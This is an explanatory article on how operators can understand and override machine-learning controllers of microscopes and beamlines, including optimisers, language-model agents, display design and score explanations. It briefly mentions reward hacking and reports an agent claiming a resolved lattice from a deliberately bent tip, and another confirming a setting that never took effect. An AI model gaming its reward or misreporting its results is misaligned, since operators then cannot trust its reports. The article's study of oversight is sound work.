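# Explaining the decisions of machine-learning systems that control scientific instruments

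## How a machine-learning controller runs an instrument

A machine-learning controller is a program that chooses a scientific instrument's next action from the measurements made so far. Some controllers are optimisers, which pick the spot on a sample where a microscope should measure next. Others are agents built on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, which operate a whole instrument by issuing commands. A human operator supervises either kind and can pause, correct or stop it. To do that well, the operator needs some understanding of the controller's choices, and the kind of explanation available depends on how the controller works. Much of the research uses two families of microscope.

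### What the microscopes measure, and what a spectrum costs

A scanning probe microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface, line by line, and records how the tip and surface interact at each position. Atomic force microscopy measures the force between them, and variants of the method also map electrical and chemical properties. A scanning tunnelling microscope measures the tiny current that flows between the tip and a conducting surface under a voltage. A scanning transmission electron microscope (STEM) uses a beam of electrons instead of a tip. It focuses the beam to a very small spot and sweeps it across a thin sample, while detectors collect the electrons that pass through.

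Both families produce images, with one brightness value per position. Both can also stop at a position and record a spectrum, a whole curve. In a STEM this is often an electron energy-loss spectrum, which shows how many electrons lost each amount of energy while passing through the sample. Its peaks mark events such as plasmons, collective oscillations of the material's electrons. A probe microscope may sweep a voltage up and down and record how the material under the tip responds. In a ferroelectric, a material whose built-in electric polarisation a voltage can reverse, the result is a hysteresis loop. The usual scientific aim is to find out how the property measured by the spectrum depends on the local structure shown in the image.

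Recording a spectrum at every point of an image is slow and can damage the sample. Roccapriore, Kalinin and Ziatdinov (2021), in *Physics discovery in nanoplasmonic systems via autonomous experiments*, spent 16 microseconds on each image pixel of their STEM and 100 milliseconds on each spectrum. At those rates, an image of 512 by 512 pixels takes about four seconds, and a spectrum at every pixel takes more than seven hours. At equal beam current, each spectrum also sends some 6,000 times as many electrons through its spot as an image pixel does, and electrons damage many samples. In probe microscopes, measuring can degrade both the surface and the tip, and an expert can take hours to reshape a bad tip. Even where time and damage allow a full grid of spectra, Kalinin, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Automated and Autonomous Experiment in Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*, call it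 highly inefficient, because most of the points fall on regions where the structure is trivial. A person or a program therefore has to choose where to take spectra.

### One cycle of deep kernel learning

The best-documented way to automate that choice is deep kernel learning (DKL), which predicts the property from the image, then measures at the points where the prediction looks most useful. Roccapriore and colleagues ran it live on a flake of MnPS₃, a layered magnetic material, to look for plasmons that occur only at its edges.

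The run began with an overview image of 50 by 50 pixels. Measuring a spectrum at every pixel would have needed only about four minutes of exposure, so beam damage was a stronger reason than time to measure only selected points. The material is beam-sensitive, and the published procedure moves the beam to a safe spot, or blanks it, after the first measurements. The software then cut out a small square patch of the image around every pixel, for instance 8 by 8 pixels, to describe the local structure there. Two or three spectra at random positions gave the controller its first examples of structure paired with property.

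A spectrum has hundreds or thousands of channels, but the controller needs a single number to optimize. The rule that reduces the spectrum to that number is called the scalarizer. For the edge plasmons, Roccapriore and colleagues fitted two peaks to the spectrum and used the ratio of their heights, which was large where the low-energy peak was strong and the bulk material's plasmon was weak.

Next the software fitted a surrogate model to the few pairs of patch and number, and used it to predict the number and its uncertainty for every patch that had no spectrum yet. An acquisition function turned each prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The instrument moved the beam to the position with the highest score and recorded a spectrum. The scalarizer reduced that spectrum to a number, the software refitted the model with the new pair, and the cycle repeated. The ordered record of positions,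 patches and spectra is called the experimental trace.

After 10 to 25 spectra, at most one per cent of the positions, the model already predicted the edge plasmons rather well. The group continued the run to 100 spectra only as a demonstration. They then repeated it with the same sample and algorithm but a different scalarizer, the maximum intensity of the spectrum. The measurements moved away from the edges and into the body of the flake, where the bulk plasmon is strong. When a microscope measures in an odd place, the reason may therefore be a rule that a person wrote before the run started.

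Scalarizers can also fail without raising an error. *Scientific exploration with expert knowledge (SEEK) in autonomous scanning probe microscopy* (Pratiush, Funakubo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that reads the position of a peak and assumes there is exactly one. If a noisy spectrum has no peak, or a spectrum unexpectedly has two, the rule still returns a number, which goes into the training data like any other. The unexpected second peak might be a sign of new physics, but the controller can't detect it because it uses only that number to make decisions, even though the instrument saves the full spectrum.

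### The surrogate model and the score

DKL joins a neural network to a Gaussian process. What matters about a Gaussian process, for anyone reading a display, is what it returns: for each candidate $x$, a mean $\mu(x)$, which is the predicted value, and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is the uncertainty of that prediction. With measured values $\mathbf{y}$, noise variance $s^2$ and a prior mean of zero, they are

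$$\mu(x)=\mathbf{k}^{\top}(K+s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}^{\top}(K+s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

The function $k$, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the patches already measured, and the vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the similarity of the new patch to each of them. So the prediction is a weighted sum of past measurements, with weights set by similarity, and it is more uncertain for patches unlike any already measured.

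The neural network decides what counts as similar. It converts each patch $x$ into a few numbers $g(x)$, the coordinates of the patch in a latent space, and the kernel then works on distances there. With a common choice of kernel, and leaving out a scale factor,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. Two patches from opposite edges of a flake can be close neighbours in this space though they lie far apart on the sample. Training adjusts the network and the kernel settings together, to make the measurements so far as probable as possible under the model.

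The uncertainty that a display shows is therefore incomplete. Kalinin (2026) points out in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* that the DKL variance is conditional on the fitted network, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether the network has learned the right notion of similarity. Early in a run, with only a handful of spectra, this omitted part may be the larger one. The formula for $\sigma^2$ contains no measured values, which affect it only through the refitted network and kernel, so adding a spectrum and refitting can increase the estimated uncertainty. Such an increase does not by itself indicate a fault.

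Three acquisition functions are common, and Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2023), in *Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions in Explainable Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy*, compared all of them on hysteresis loops from a ferroelectric film. For a controller that tries to raise the scalarizer's value, the upper confidence bound is

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{UCB}}(x)=\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x),$$

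where the operator sets $\beta$: a large value sends the instrument to unfamiliar structures, a small one keeps it near the best predictions. Expected improvement asks by how much, on average, a new measurement would beat the best value so far, $y^{+}$, counting any shortfall as zero:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{EI}}(x)=\bigl(\mu(x)-y^{+}-\xi\bigr)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma(x)\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-y^{+}-\xi}{\sigma(x)}.$$

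Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\xi$ is a small margin, 0.01 in the MnPS₃ experiment, that shifts the balance towards exploration. Maximum uncertainty drops the prediction altogether:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{MU}}(x)=\sigma(x).$$

The choice of rule can change which candidate is measured next, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best value so far is 1.0, candidate A has a predicted value of 1.1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and candidate B has a predicted value of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.6. Maximum uncertainty selects B. Expected improvement with no margin also selects B, with a score of 0.153 against 0.108 for A, even though B's predicted value is below the best so far. The upper confidence bound selects B when $\beta$ is above 0.6 and A when it is below. An operator who assumes that the controller selects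 for high predicted values could easily mistake a correct choice of B for an error.

All three functions look only one step ahead. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is good enough in practice, because elaborate planning with an approximate model is rarely worth the effort, except perhaps when the experiment allows very few measurements. Kalinin thinks looking only one step ahead has held microscopy back. In a simulation built on stored STEM data, he had a second, learned component decide whether to take a new image or a spectrum, while an acquisition function still chose the location. Other groups have changed the goal. *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2026) describes a DKL controller whose score rewards responses unlike those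 in a chosen set of earlier measurements, so it searches for variety instead of the maximum sought with the standard functions.

The policy is the whole rule by which the controller chooses its actions. It includes the acquisition function and the scalarizer, and it may include deliberate randomness. Under an epsilon-greedy rule, for example, the controller ignores the scores in a small fraction of steps and picks a point at random.

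### One cycle of a language-model agent

A language-model agent starts from a plain-language instruction. In *TEM Agent*, Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025) connected a commercial model to an electron microscope at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and asked it for a tilt series in five-degree steps, with refocusing between steps. A tilt series is a set of images taken at successive tilts, from which software can reconstruct the sample in three dimensions. The model first wrote a to-do list. Then it queried the current settings, focused, took an image, tilted the stage and repeated the cycle.

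The model produces only text. To move the stage, it writes a tool call, which is structured text, often in the data format JSON, that names an operation and its settings. Software around the model, called the harness, parses that text and turns it into a command for the instrument. The instrument's response, called the readback, returns to the model as further input. The model then produces its next call from the instruction, the plan, the earlier calls and their readbacks. The readback can contain little information. When TEM Agent takes an image, the model gets only a file name and the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the brightness. Wall and colleagues had tried returning the whole image, but this raised the cost and gave mixed results. Their operator and their agent therefore had very different information about the same image.

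Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in more detail for Quailbot, their harness for a tunnelling microscope, in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*. The agent has four tools: one reads a parameter, one sets it, one ramps it from one value to another, and one runs a named action such as a voltage pulse. Before a run, the operator writes a file that lists what the agent may do and which measurements belong to each operation. When the agent issues a call that would change something, the harness checks it against that file, executes it, takes the linked measurements, returns them to the agent and writes the whole record to a log before the agent chooses again.

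The check matters because language models readily produce correctly formatted calls with absurd content. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) gives the examples of a stage tilt of 95 degrees, a negative exposure and a measuring region outside the image. In *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab*, Leutner, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let agents run a magnetic-imaging microscope, with limits on values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths set in a fixed configuration that the agents could not change. An agent can still make bad choices within such limits. In one run, which turned magnetic stripes into round magnetic whirls called skyrmions, a permitted pulse at the seventh step wiped out the skyrmions, and the agent had to create them again.

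One kind of controller can also use the other. TEM Agent's focusing tool is an optimiser of the sort described above, so one instruction can lead to both a plan from the language model and a series of scored choices by the optimiser as it carries out part of that plan.

### What each kind of controller can explain

An optimiser chooses each point by calculation. Anyone with the measurements, the fitted model and the acquisition function can recompute the score of every candidate point and reproduce the ranking. This explains exactly why the chosen point came first, but not why the network treated two patches as similar or whether the score was worth pursuing. Pratiush and colleagues show a case on a ferroelectric film where correctly calculated scores would have led to wasted measurements. Standard DKL gave its highest scores to regions whose polarisation lies in the plane of the surface,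 where their vertical measurement could detect almost nothing.

A language-model agent provides no such score for its choice of action. It produces commands and text, some of which reads as reasoning. A log can record the commands and readbacks, but the reasoning is another output of the same model, and an operator cannot recompute the choice from it. Running the agent again is not a reliable check either, because Wall and colleagues found that repeated attempts at the same prompt led to different sequences of actions. Explaining an agent's step therefore depends much more on checking its text against the log.

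For either kind, an explanation is information that lets the operator work out why the controller chose one action over the alternatives and what would have made it choose differently. An override is any intervention that replaces, blocks or redirects what the controller would have done. It can be as small as refusing a single tool call. *EAA* (2026), an agent system for materials characterisation, allows this by letting users require human approval before a tool runs. An override can also change the policy during a run, for example by introducing a new acquisition function. Liu and colleagues favour having people adjust the policy while the controller chooses individual measurements, because people decide too slowly to vet every one.

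Explanations and overrides serve appropriate reliance, which means accepting the controller's correct choices and rejecting its wrong ones. Quailbot's runs include both cases. In one, the agent reported that it had restored a damaged tip well enough to resolve the sample's atomic lattice, and an expert who examined the raw images agreed. In another, the operator had bent the tip on purpose without telling the agent. The agent again reported a resolved lattice, but the operator rejected the claim, and neither of them ever got full resolution from that tip.

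More trust in the controller is not in itself an improvement. Suppose a controller makes 100 choices, 90 good and 10 bad, and the operator accepts 80 of the good ones and 5 of the bad. A display that merely makes the controller look more dependable might raise those figures to 88 and 9, so the operator accepts eight more good choices and four more bad ones. That is probably worthwhile if a bad choice wastes one spectrum, but not if it drives the tip into the surface.

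Seeing uncertainty fall on a screen is an obvious source of this undiscriminating trust. In his simulation, Kalinin compared each drop in a model's own uncertainty with the change in its error on measurements hidden from it. For DKL, the two were barely related from one step to the next, though he leaves open the possibility that choosing points by uncertainty helps over more steps. For another type of neural network, the relationship was reversed, and predictions could get worse as uncertainty fell.

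## Listing what the operator must be able to see

A laboratory has to decide what the operator's display will show before a run starts, because the instrument can then work faster than the operator can follow. The MnPS₃ flake was measured at 100 milliseconds per spectrum, so 200 spectra would take 20 seconds of exposure. If an operator needed 15 seconds to accept or refuse each proposed point, reviewing all 200 would take 50 minutes. Moving the beam and refitting the model also add time to each cycle, but the approvals would probably still be the main delay.

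### Why the operator sets policy and the controller picks points

*Human-in-the-loop* (Kalinin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues for the division of labour that Liu and colleagues also favour. The controller works at the microscope's speed, while the operator monitors progress "at human rates" and adjusts the policy. Part of its argument is that electron microscopes now produce data faster than people can analyse it or react to it, and that people can't use the spectral data until it has been reduced to flat maps, usually after the experiment.

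The rest of the argument is that the controller should not run alone. An experiment's contribution to its objective, such as making a solar-cell material more stable, may become clear only much later. The controller needs a number straight away, called a reward, which the scalarizer supplies in DKL. The controller can raise this reward without serving the objective, a failure known as reward hacking. Optimisers also tend to get stuck measuring around one spot.

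This was an opinion piece, but later simulations support its point about getting stuck. Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues (2024), in *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment*, replayed DKL on stored STEM data from plasmonic nanoparticles, with different patch sizes and acquisition functions. Many combinations got stuck, more often with small patches, and no setting reliably prevented it. Changing the policy redirected the measurements, as it had on the MnPS₃ flake, but this doesn't show that operators would steer the experiment well.

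If the division is right, it rules out approving every point on a fast instrument, and also any explanation that the operator must read before each measurement. It also rules out fixing the policy at the start and leaving the run unsupervised. The case against approving each action is weaker for slow instruments. In an earlier review, Kalinin and colleagues wrote that a typical probe-microscope image takes one to ten minutes and a STEM dataset about a second or less, and a person can reasonably check an action that takes minutes. Judging single points can also make sense early in a fast run. In BOARS, a system described in the 2023 article, the operator rates the first spectra by eye to define what the controller should look for, and the controller then continues alone.

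A display is the wrong protection against mistakes that do damage before anyone could read a warning, such as a tip hitting the surface. The 2023 article suggests a "guardian angel" module to predict risks to the instrument, and Kalinin would keep beam blanking, safe interruption and a fixed fallback inside the instrument's control layer.

Even policy changes can be slow. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents run a synchrotron X-ray beamline while a Gaussian process chose the measurement positions and one scientist directed the experiment. The scientist requested 23 changes, such as a new objective or search region. The median time from a request to the first measurement under the new configuration was 22 minutes, partly because agents had to write code. A run on a fast microscope could be over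 by then, so the laboratory should build ready-made controls for the changes it is likely to want.

### The controller's decisions and the operator's questions

The table lists the main decisions in a spectroscopy run. The times assume a STEM.

| Decision | Operator's question | Information that answers it | Time available | Can a mistake be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target property | Does a high number mean the feature I am looking for? | Raw spectra with high, middling and low numbers, each with the fitted peaks or energy band drawn on it | As long as needed before the run; minutes at a pause | Partly. Software can rescore saved spectra, but the time and dose are gone |
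| Region | Does this area contain the structures of interest, and is the image still aligned with the sample? | Overview image with the search area outlined, beside a recent image | Minutes before the run; less once the sample drifts | Usually, at the cost of a new image and more dose |
| Next point | Why here, and what was the best alternative? | Predicted value, uncertainty and score for both points, with earlier positions on the image | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | No, if the measurement changes the spot, though the loss is usually one spectrum |
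| Instrument settings | Did the instrument do what the controller requested? | Requested and executed values, completion status and permitted limits | Often less than a person's reaction time | A wrong exposure time, often; a crashed tip or damaged sample, no |
| Stopping | Would more spectra change the answer? | Budget left, and prediction error on spectra kept out of the fitting | Minutes, if the display raises the question early | Stopping early, only while the operator can still find the same region; stopping late, no |

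The last column depends on the sample as well as the decision. In a beam-sensitive material such as MnPS₃, a spectrum can damage the spot it measures. In a ferroelectric, recording a hysteresis loop necessarily switches the polarisation under the tip. Returning to a region later is also hard, and microscopists normally assume they won't find it again unless they have made marks to guide them.

Some changes can be reversed in the software but still set the experiment back. Pratiush and colleagues note that an operator can change the patch size mid-run, but the software must then retrain the whole model. The points already measured were good choices only under the old patch size, and at best they give the retrained model a larger set of starting examples. The patch-size control should therefore carry a warning, which the control for the exploration setting $\beta$ does not need.

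The instrument-settings row specifies executed values because a configured value can fail to take effect. At the X-ray beamline, the scientist asked for a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the code. A panel listing the configuration would have shown 0.01 mm throughout. Kalinin asks manufacturers to report the settings an instrument actually used, and whether each acquisition finished, timed out, was cancelled or stopped partway.

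The list gets longer when the controller can do more. In Kalinin's simulations, for example, the controller could also set the scan speed and decide when to correct its position for drift. These corrections made the measurements more accurate but left time for fewer spectra, and each one required a new image before the next spectrum. An operator who sees the spectrum count stop rising needs to know whether the controller is correcting for drift or has failed.

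### Situation awareness and agent transparency

The table lists the facts to show, but an operator also has to put them together. Human-factors researchers call the result situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition, quoted in a National Academies Press volume, covers perceiving the relevant elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. Endsley treats these as levels, each building on the one before.

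Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, converted this description of what a person knows into requirements for what a display provides. Their model, written for military robots and planning software, also has three levels:

- Level 1 gives the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 gives its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
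- Level 3 gives the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty.

Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not have to build on one another. An operator short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without seeing the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also warn that every added item gives the operator more to read. They do not expect transparency to raise trust in general, because a display that reveals an unreliable agent should lower it. A later paper, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes a display for a supply-carrying robot that designers built up one level at a time. In one trial, adding marks for uncertainty to the full display did not improve awareness further.

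Suppose a STEM run on nanoparticles is meant to find places where plasmons at the particle edges are strong. After 60 of 200 spectra, the operator perceives that the last 15 positions all surround one cluster of particles. To comprehend this, the operator must decide whether the cluster really has the strongest signal, the search is trapped, or the sample has moved. If the search is trapped, the operator can project that most of the remaining 140 spectra will come from the same place.

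The designer can use the transparency model to decide what the display should show. At level 1, the display shows that the controller is maximising intensity in the edge-plasmon band and marks the next position. At level 2, it shows the predicted value and uncertainty that led the controller to choose that position, the same figures for the best point away from the cluster, and any areas that the limits exclude. At level 3, it shows the range in which the next measurement should fall and a forecast of where the following points will be.

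That forecast takes some extra work, since a standard DKL controller plans only one point ahead. The software can treat its own prediction as the next measurement, update the model and choose again, perhaps ten times. The forecast is rough, because real spectra will differ from the predictions. Showing where the controller would go next under a different $\beta$ is easier, because the software only has to rescore the same candidates. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) counts answering such "what if" questions as part of projection.

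The operator could still miss the drift even if all of this were correct. If the sample has moved, the software pairs each new spectrum with the wrong image patch, and the display shows scores from a model trained on those wrong pairs. Endsley's definition covers the whole situation, not just the agent described by the transparency model. A microscope display therefore needs a recent image and an estimate of drift, even though neither explains a choice the controller made.

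### What different users need

A run at a shared facility usually involves at least an instrument scientist, who knows how the microscope behaves and is responsible for it, and a visiting researcher, who knows the sample and the scientific question. In Kalinin's similar division, manufacturers can supply reliable controls and telemetry, the facility must measure how the instrument responds under local conditions, and users must define the objective. A developer may also need to find out later why the controller behaved as it did.

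The instrument scientist mainly needs to see executed settings, limits, dose, drift and failed commands. It also helps to know whether the current image resembles those the model can handle. *Mind the Gap* (Guinan, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) varied resolution and magnification separately until an atom-finding network failed, and used the results to set concrete requirements for new images. A display could use such requirements to warn that an image lies outside the tested range.

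For the visiting researcher, the raw data and the positions on the sample matter most. In the beamline sessions, the scientist often caught errors, such as fits that reported an orientation where there was no valid peak, by looking at plots, while agents often diagnosed faults from code and logs. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one scientist at one beamline and a language model did most of the error classification. *From Overload to Insights* (2026) reports informal interviews with eight people at a users' meeting of two German X-ray facilities. They rated help with plotting complex data among the most valuable features of an AI assistant and considered daily summaries of experiment logs an optional extra. The interviews concerned analysis after the experiment, so they are only weak evidence about live displays.

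A facility can ask its users what they need to see. Respondents to the questionnaire in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) rate ten steps from 1 to 5 on whether they would need to check the result themselves before trusting it. They also say whether a full explanation and the code would be enough without any plot or image. Both questions would transfer easily to a microscope run.

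The developer can wait until the run is over but needs much more detail. *Atlas* (2026), which deals with long runs by research agents, recommends showing what the agent chose, what it rejected, why, and the result. According to *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), instrument archives preserve actions and outcomes but not the judgement that connected them, and nobody can reliably recover that judgement afterwards. The software therefore has to save the scores of rejected candidates during the run, even if the live display never shows them.

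### A specification for a 200-point run

The nanoparticle run collects 200 spectra of 100 milliseconds each. If moving the beam and refitting the model take five seconds per point, the run lasts about 17 minutes without pauses. The numbers below are starting values, which a facility should adjust to its instrument and sample.

- Before the run, the researcher confirms the search area on the overview image and checks the scalarizer on a few spectra from a spare area. The instrument scientist sets limits on dose, exposure time and beam position.
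- The first ten spectra come from random positions, and the software keeps them out of the fitting. They later serve as a rough test of the model's predictions, since its own uncertainty is a poor guide to its error.
- During the run, the screen shows the latest position on the image, the raw spectrum with the edge-plasmon band marked, the number of spectra left, requested and executed settings, and estimated drift. One line states the current target and acquisition function.
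- On request, the operator sees the chosen point beside the best alternative elsewhere, with predicted value, uncertainty and score for each, and a forecast of the next ten positions.
- The run pauses with the beam blanked after 20, 50, 100 and 150 spectra. The early pause catches a bad scalarizer while it has cost little. At each pause the display shows the error on the ten test spectra, and the operator can continue, stop, or use a prepared control to change the energy band, $\beta$ or the search area.
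- After each pause the instrument takes a fresh low-dose image and corrects its position, because the sample keeps drifting while the operator thinks.
- The instrument blanks the beam without waiting for the operator if a command exceeds a limit, an acquisition fails or the estimated drift passes two pixels.
- For every step, including failed ones, the software saves the command, executed settings, raw spectrum, calibration state, model version, all candidate scores and any change the operator made, with the time of each.

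## Explaining a single measurement choice

An operator who asks "why this point next?" usually has another point in mind, perhaps one that looks more promising on the image. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts the psychologist Hilton's idea that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites research in philosophy and social science on people's preference for "why P rather than Q?" over "why P?". A good answer therefore compares the chosen point with a particular alternative.

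### Predicted value against uncertainty

The upper confidence bound is the easiest score to explain because it is a sum: the predicted value plus $\beta$ times the uncertainty. Take two invented candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Score at $\beta=1$ | Score at $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The controller picks A at $\beta=1$ and B at $\beta=2$. The gap between the scores splits into the same two parts:

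$$\alpha(B)-\alpha(A)=(\mu_B-\mu_A)+\beta(\sigma_B-\sigma_A).$$

At $\beta=2$ this is $-0.25+0.30=0.05$. B loses 0.25 on predicted value and gains 0.30 on uncertainty, so the controller picks it to learn about an unfamiliar structure, even though the model predicts a weaker signal there. Setting the gap to zero gives the exploration weight at which the choice flips:

$$\beta^{*}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma_B-\sigma_A}=\frac{0.25}{0.15}\approx 1.67.$$

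If only 20 spectra remain and the aim is to find the strongest signal, an operator who sees that a point was chosen for its uncertainty has reason to lower $\beta$. Early in the run, the same choice is probably fine. The flip point also indicates how firm the choice was. With $\beta$ set to 2, a modest change would have switched the choice to A, while at $\beta=5$ the change would have had to be drastic. If A had had both a higher predicted value and higher uncertainty than B, no positive $\beta$ would have selected B, and an operator who still preferred B would have to question the model or the target instead.

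The model's own error can also change the ranking. At $\beta=2$, A would have come first if B's predicted value had been just over 0.05 lower, about a quarter of B's stated uncertainty. With such a narrow margin, an operator with a good reason to prefer A loses very little by choosing it.

Comparing only two points can mislead, though. A third candidate, C, with a predicted value of 0.72 and an uncertainty of 0.11, would score 0.83 at $\beta=1$ and 0.94 at $\beta=2$, coming second both times. But it would come first for $\beta$ between about 1.33 and 1.89, so an operator who lowered $\beta$ from 2 to 1.6 to get A would get C instead. The software should therefore rescore all the candidates over a range of $\beta$ and list the winner in each interval.

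The software also needs a rule for choosing the alternative. *Bayesian Active Learning for Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2022) puts the number of patches at about $(M-N)^2$ for an image $M$ pixels wide and patches $N$ pixels wide, which gives 1,764 candidates for a 50-pixel image and 8-pixel patches. Two patches one pixel apart share 56 of their 64 pixels, so the point with the second-highest score is often the chosen point's neighbour, and comparing the two would explain little. Requiring the alternative to lie at least one patch width away removes the overlap. The alternative may still show the same kind of structure, so an operator who wants a different kind also needs a minimum distance in latent space.

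A flip point holds for one step only. Liu and colleagues note that software can work out how replacing the scalarizer after a run would have changed one decision, but that a different decision would have led to different measurements and so to a different model. The same is true of changing $\beta$. Even if the controller would have chosen C at $\beta = 1.6$, the whole run would not necessarily have gone better.

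### Scores that do not split

Expected improvement is common in microscopy. *Automated experiment in 4D-STEM* (2021) used it with an instrument that records a diffraction pattern at each beam position, and *Experimental discovery of structure-property relationships in ferroelectric materials via active learning* (2021) also used it. Both terms in its formula depend on the predicted value $\mu$ and the uncertainty $\sigma$, so labelling one term "prediction" and the other "uncertainty" would be wrong. For a candidate with a predicted value of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.6, against a best value of 1.0 and no margin, the terms are −0.07 and 0.23. Halving only the uncertainty changes them to −0.05 and 0.10. A better display lists $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the chosen point and the alternative, and reports whether the choice would stay the same if the chosen point had the alternative's uncertainty.

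If the controller chose the point by maximum uncertainty, the display should state that the predicted value played no part. The novelty-seeking controller in *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* scores a candidate by its average distance, in the space of responses, from its nearest neighbours among a select group of earlier measurements. The natural explanation is to show those neighbouring spectra next to the predicted response. If an epsilon-greedy rule picked the point at random, the display should report only that, since any explanation based on scores would be false.

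Some measures work with any score. In *Building Trust in Black-box Optimization*, Nezami and Anahideh (2026) propose the mean distance between a candidate and all earlier measurements, where a large distance suggests exploration. They consider explanations too narrow if they are tied to Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods these controllers belong to. For a microscope, the distance to the nearest earlier measurement would probably work better than the mean. If 19 of 20 spectra come from the far side of a flake and the candidate lies beside the twentieth, the mean distance is large even though the controller has already measured almost the same spot. Computing the nearest distance in latent space would reflect similarity as the model represents it, including any mistakes in that representation.

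### Which setting drove the choice

Some optimisers adjust the instrument instead of choosing a spot on the sample. Kalinin mentions work on correcting lens aberrations in STEM and on tuning tapping-mode force microscopy, in which a vibrating tip touches the surface only briefly in each cycle. Each candidate is then a list of named settings, such as drive amplitude and feedback gain, and the operator may want to know which settings led the optimiser to favour it.

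Shapley values, introduced in game theory in 1953, divide a total among the players who produced it. Imagine the players joining one at a time. Each player's contribution is the change in the total when they join, averaged over every possible order. For $p$ players and a value $v(S)$ for each group $S$, player $j$ receives

$$\phi_j(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-1-|S|)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

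where $P$ is the set of all players. In machine learning the players are usually a model's inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary.

Suppose that in a tuning problem the average score over all combinations of settings is 0.40. Fixing the drive amplitude at its proposed value raises the average to 0.60, fixing the gain alone raises it to 0.50, and fixing both raises it to 0.90. Fixing the amplitude first adds 0.20, and fixing it second adds 0.40, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The gain adds 0.10 if fixed first and 0.30 if fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.50, including the part that appears only when both settings are fixed.

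Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, apply this calculation to the acquisition function instead of the prediction. Their method, ShapleyBO, relies on a property called linearity: the Shapley value of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the separate Shapley values. For the upper confidence bound this gives

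$$\phi_j(\mu+\beta\sigma)=\phi_j(\mu)+\beta\,\phi_j(\sigma).$$

Each setting therefore gets two contributions, one through the predicted value (exploitation) and one through the uncertainty (exploration). Rodemann and colleagues minimise their target, so they subtract the uncertainty, and negative contributions count in favour of a choice.

One of their tests used a function of two settings, $\theta_1^2+2\theta_2^2$, with noise that depended mostly on $\theta_1$. Its score had a third part, which steered the optimiser away from noisy regions. In the first iteration, the contributions of $\theta_2$ were

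$$-163.1+2.2+1.5=-159.4,$$

through predicted value, uncertainty and noise in that order. The value chosen for $\theta_2$ was thus attractive almost entirely because it lowered the predicted result. Uncertainty and noise counted slightly against it. Because they had designed the function, Rodemann and colleagues knew that $\theta_2$ should matter more for the prediction and $\theta_1$ more for the noise, and their averages over 30 runs showed both. This is good evidence that the arithmetic recovers a simple structure that the model has learned. Their test of whether the method helps people used simulated people.

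ShapleyBO can be applied almost unchanged to a microscope with half a dozen named settings. However, it explains why the proposal scores better than an average combination of settings, while the operator probably wants to know why it beat the current settings or the runner-up. The average may also include combinations that nobody would use, such as a gain so high that the feedback oscillates. One remedy is to compute the score for each subset $S$ by taking the settings in $S$ from the proposal and the others from the alternative. The contributions then add up to the difference between the two scores, and by linearity each one still splits into a part from the prediction and a part from the uncertainty. With ten settings, this takes at most 1,024 evaluations of the score and no new measurements.

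### Offering candidates, ranges or simpler settings

CoExBO presents the operator with two candidates. Adachi, Planden and colleagues developed it in *Looping in the Human* (2024) for battery research, where an expert may be able to tell which of two electrolytes looks better but not write down a rule. The expert first compares random pairs, 100 of them in the published experiments, and the software uses the answers to model the expert's preferences. In each round it then proposes the point with the highest upper confidence bound and a second point whose score also includes those preferences. The weight of the preferences fades over time, so in the long run the search behaves like an ordinary optimiser even if the expert was wrong, but this guarantee is little help in a short session.

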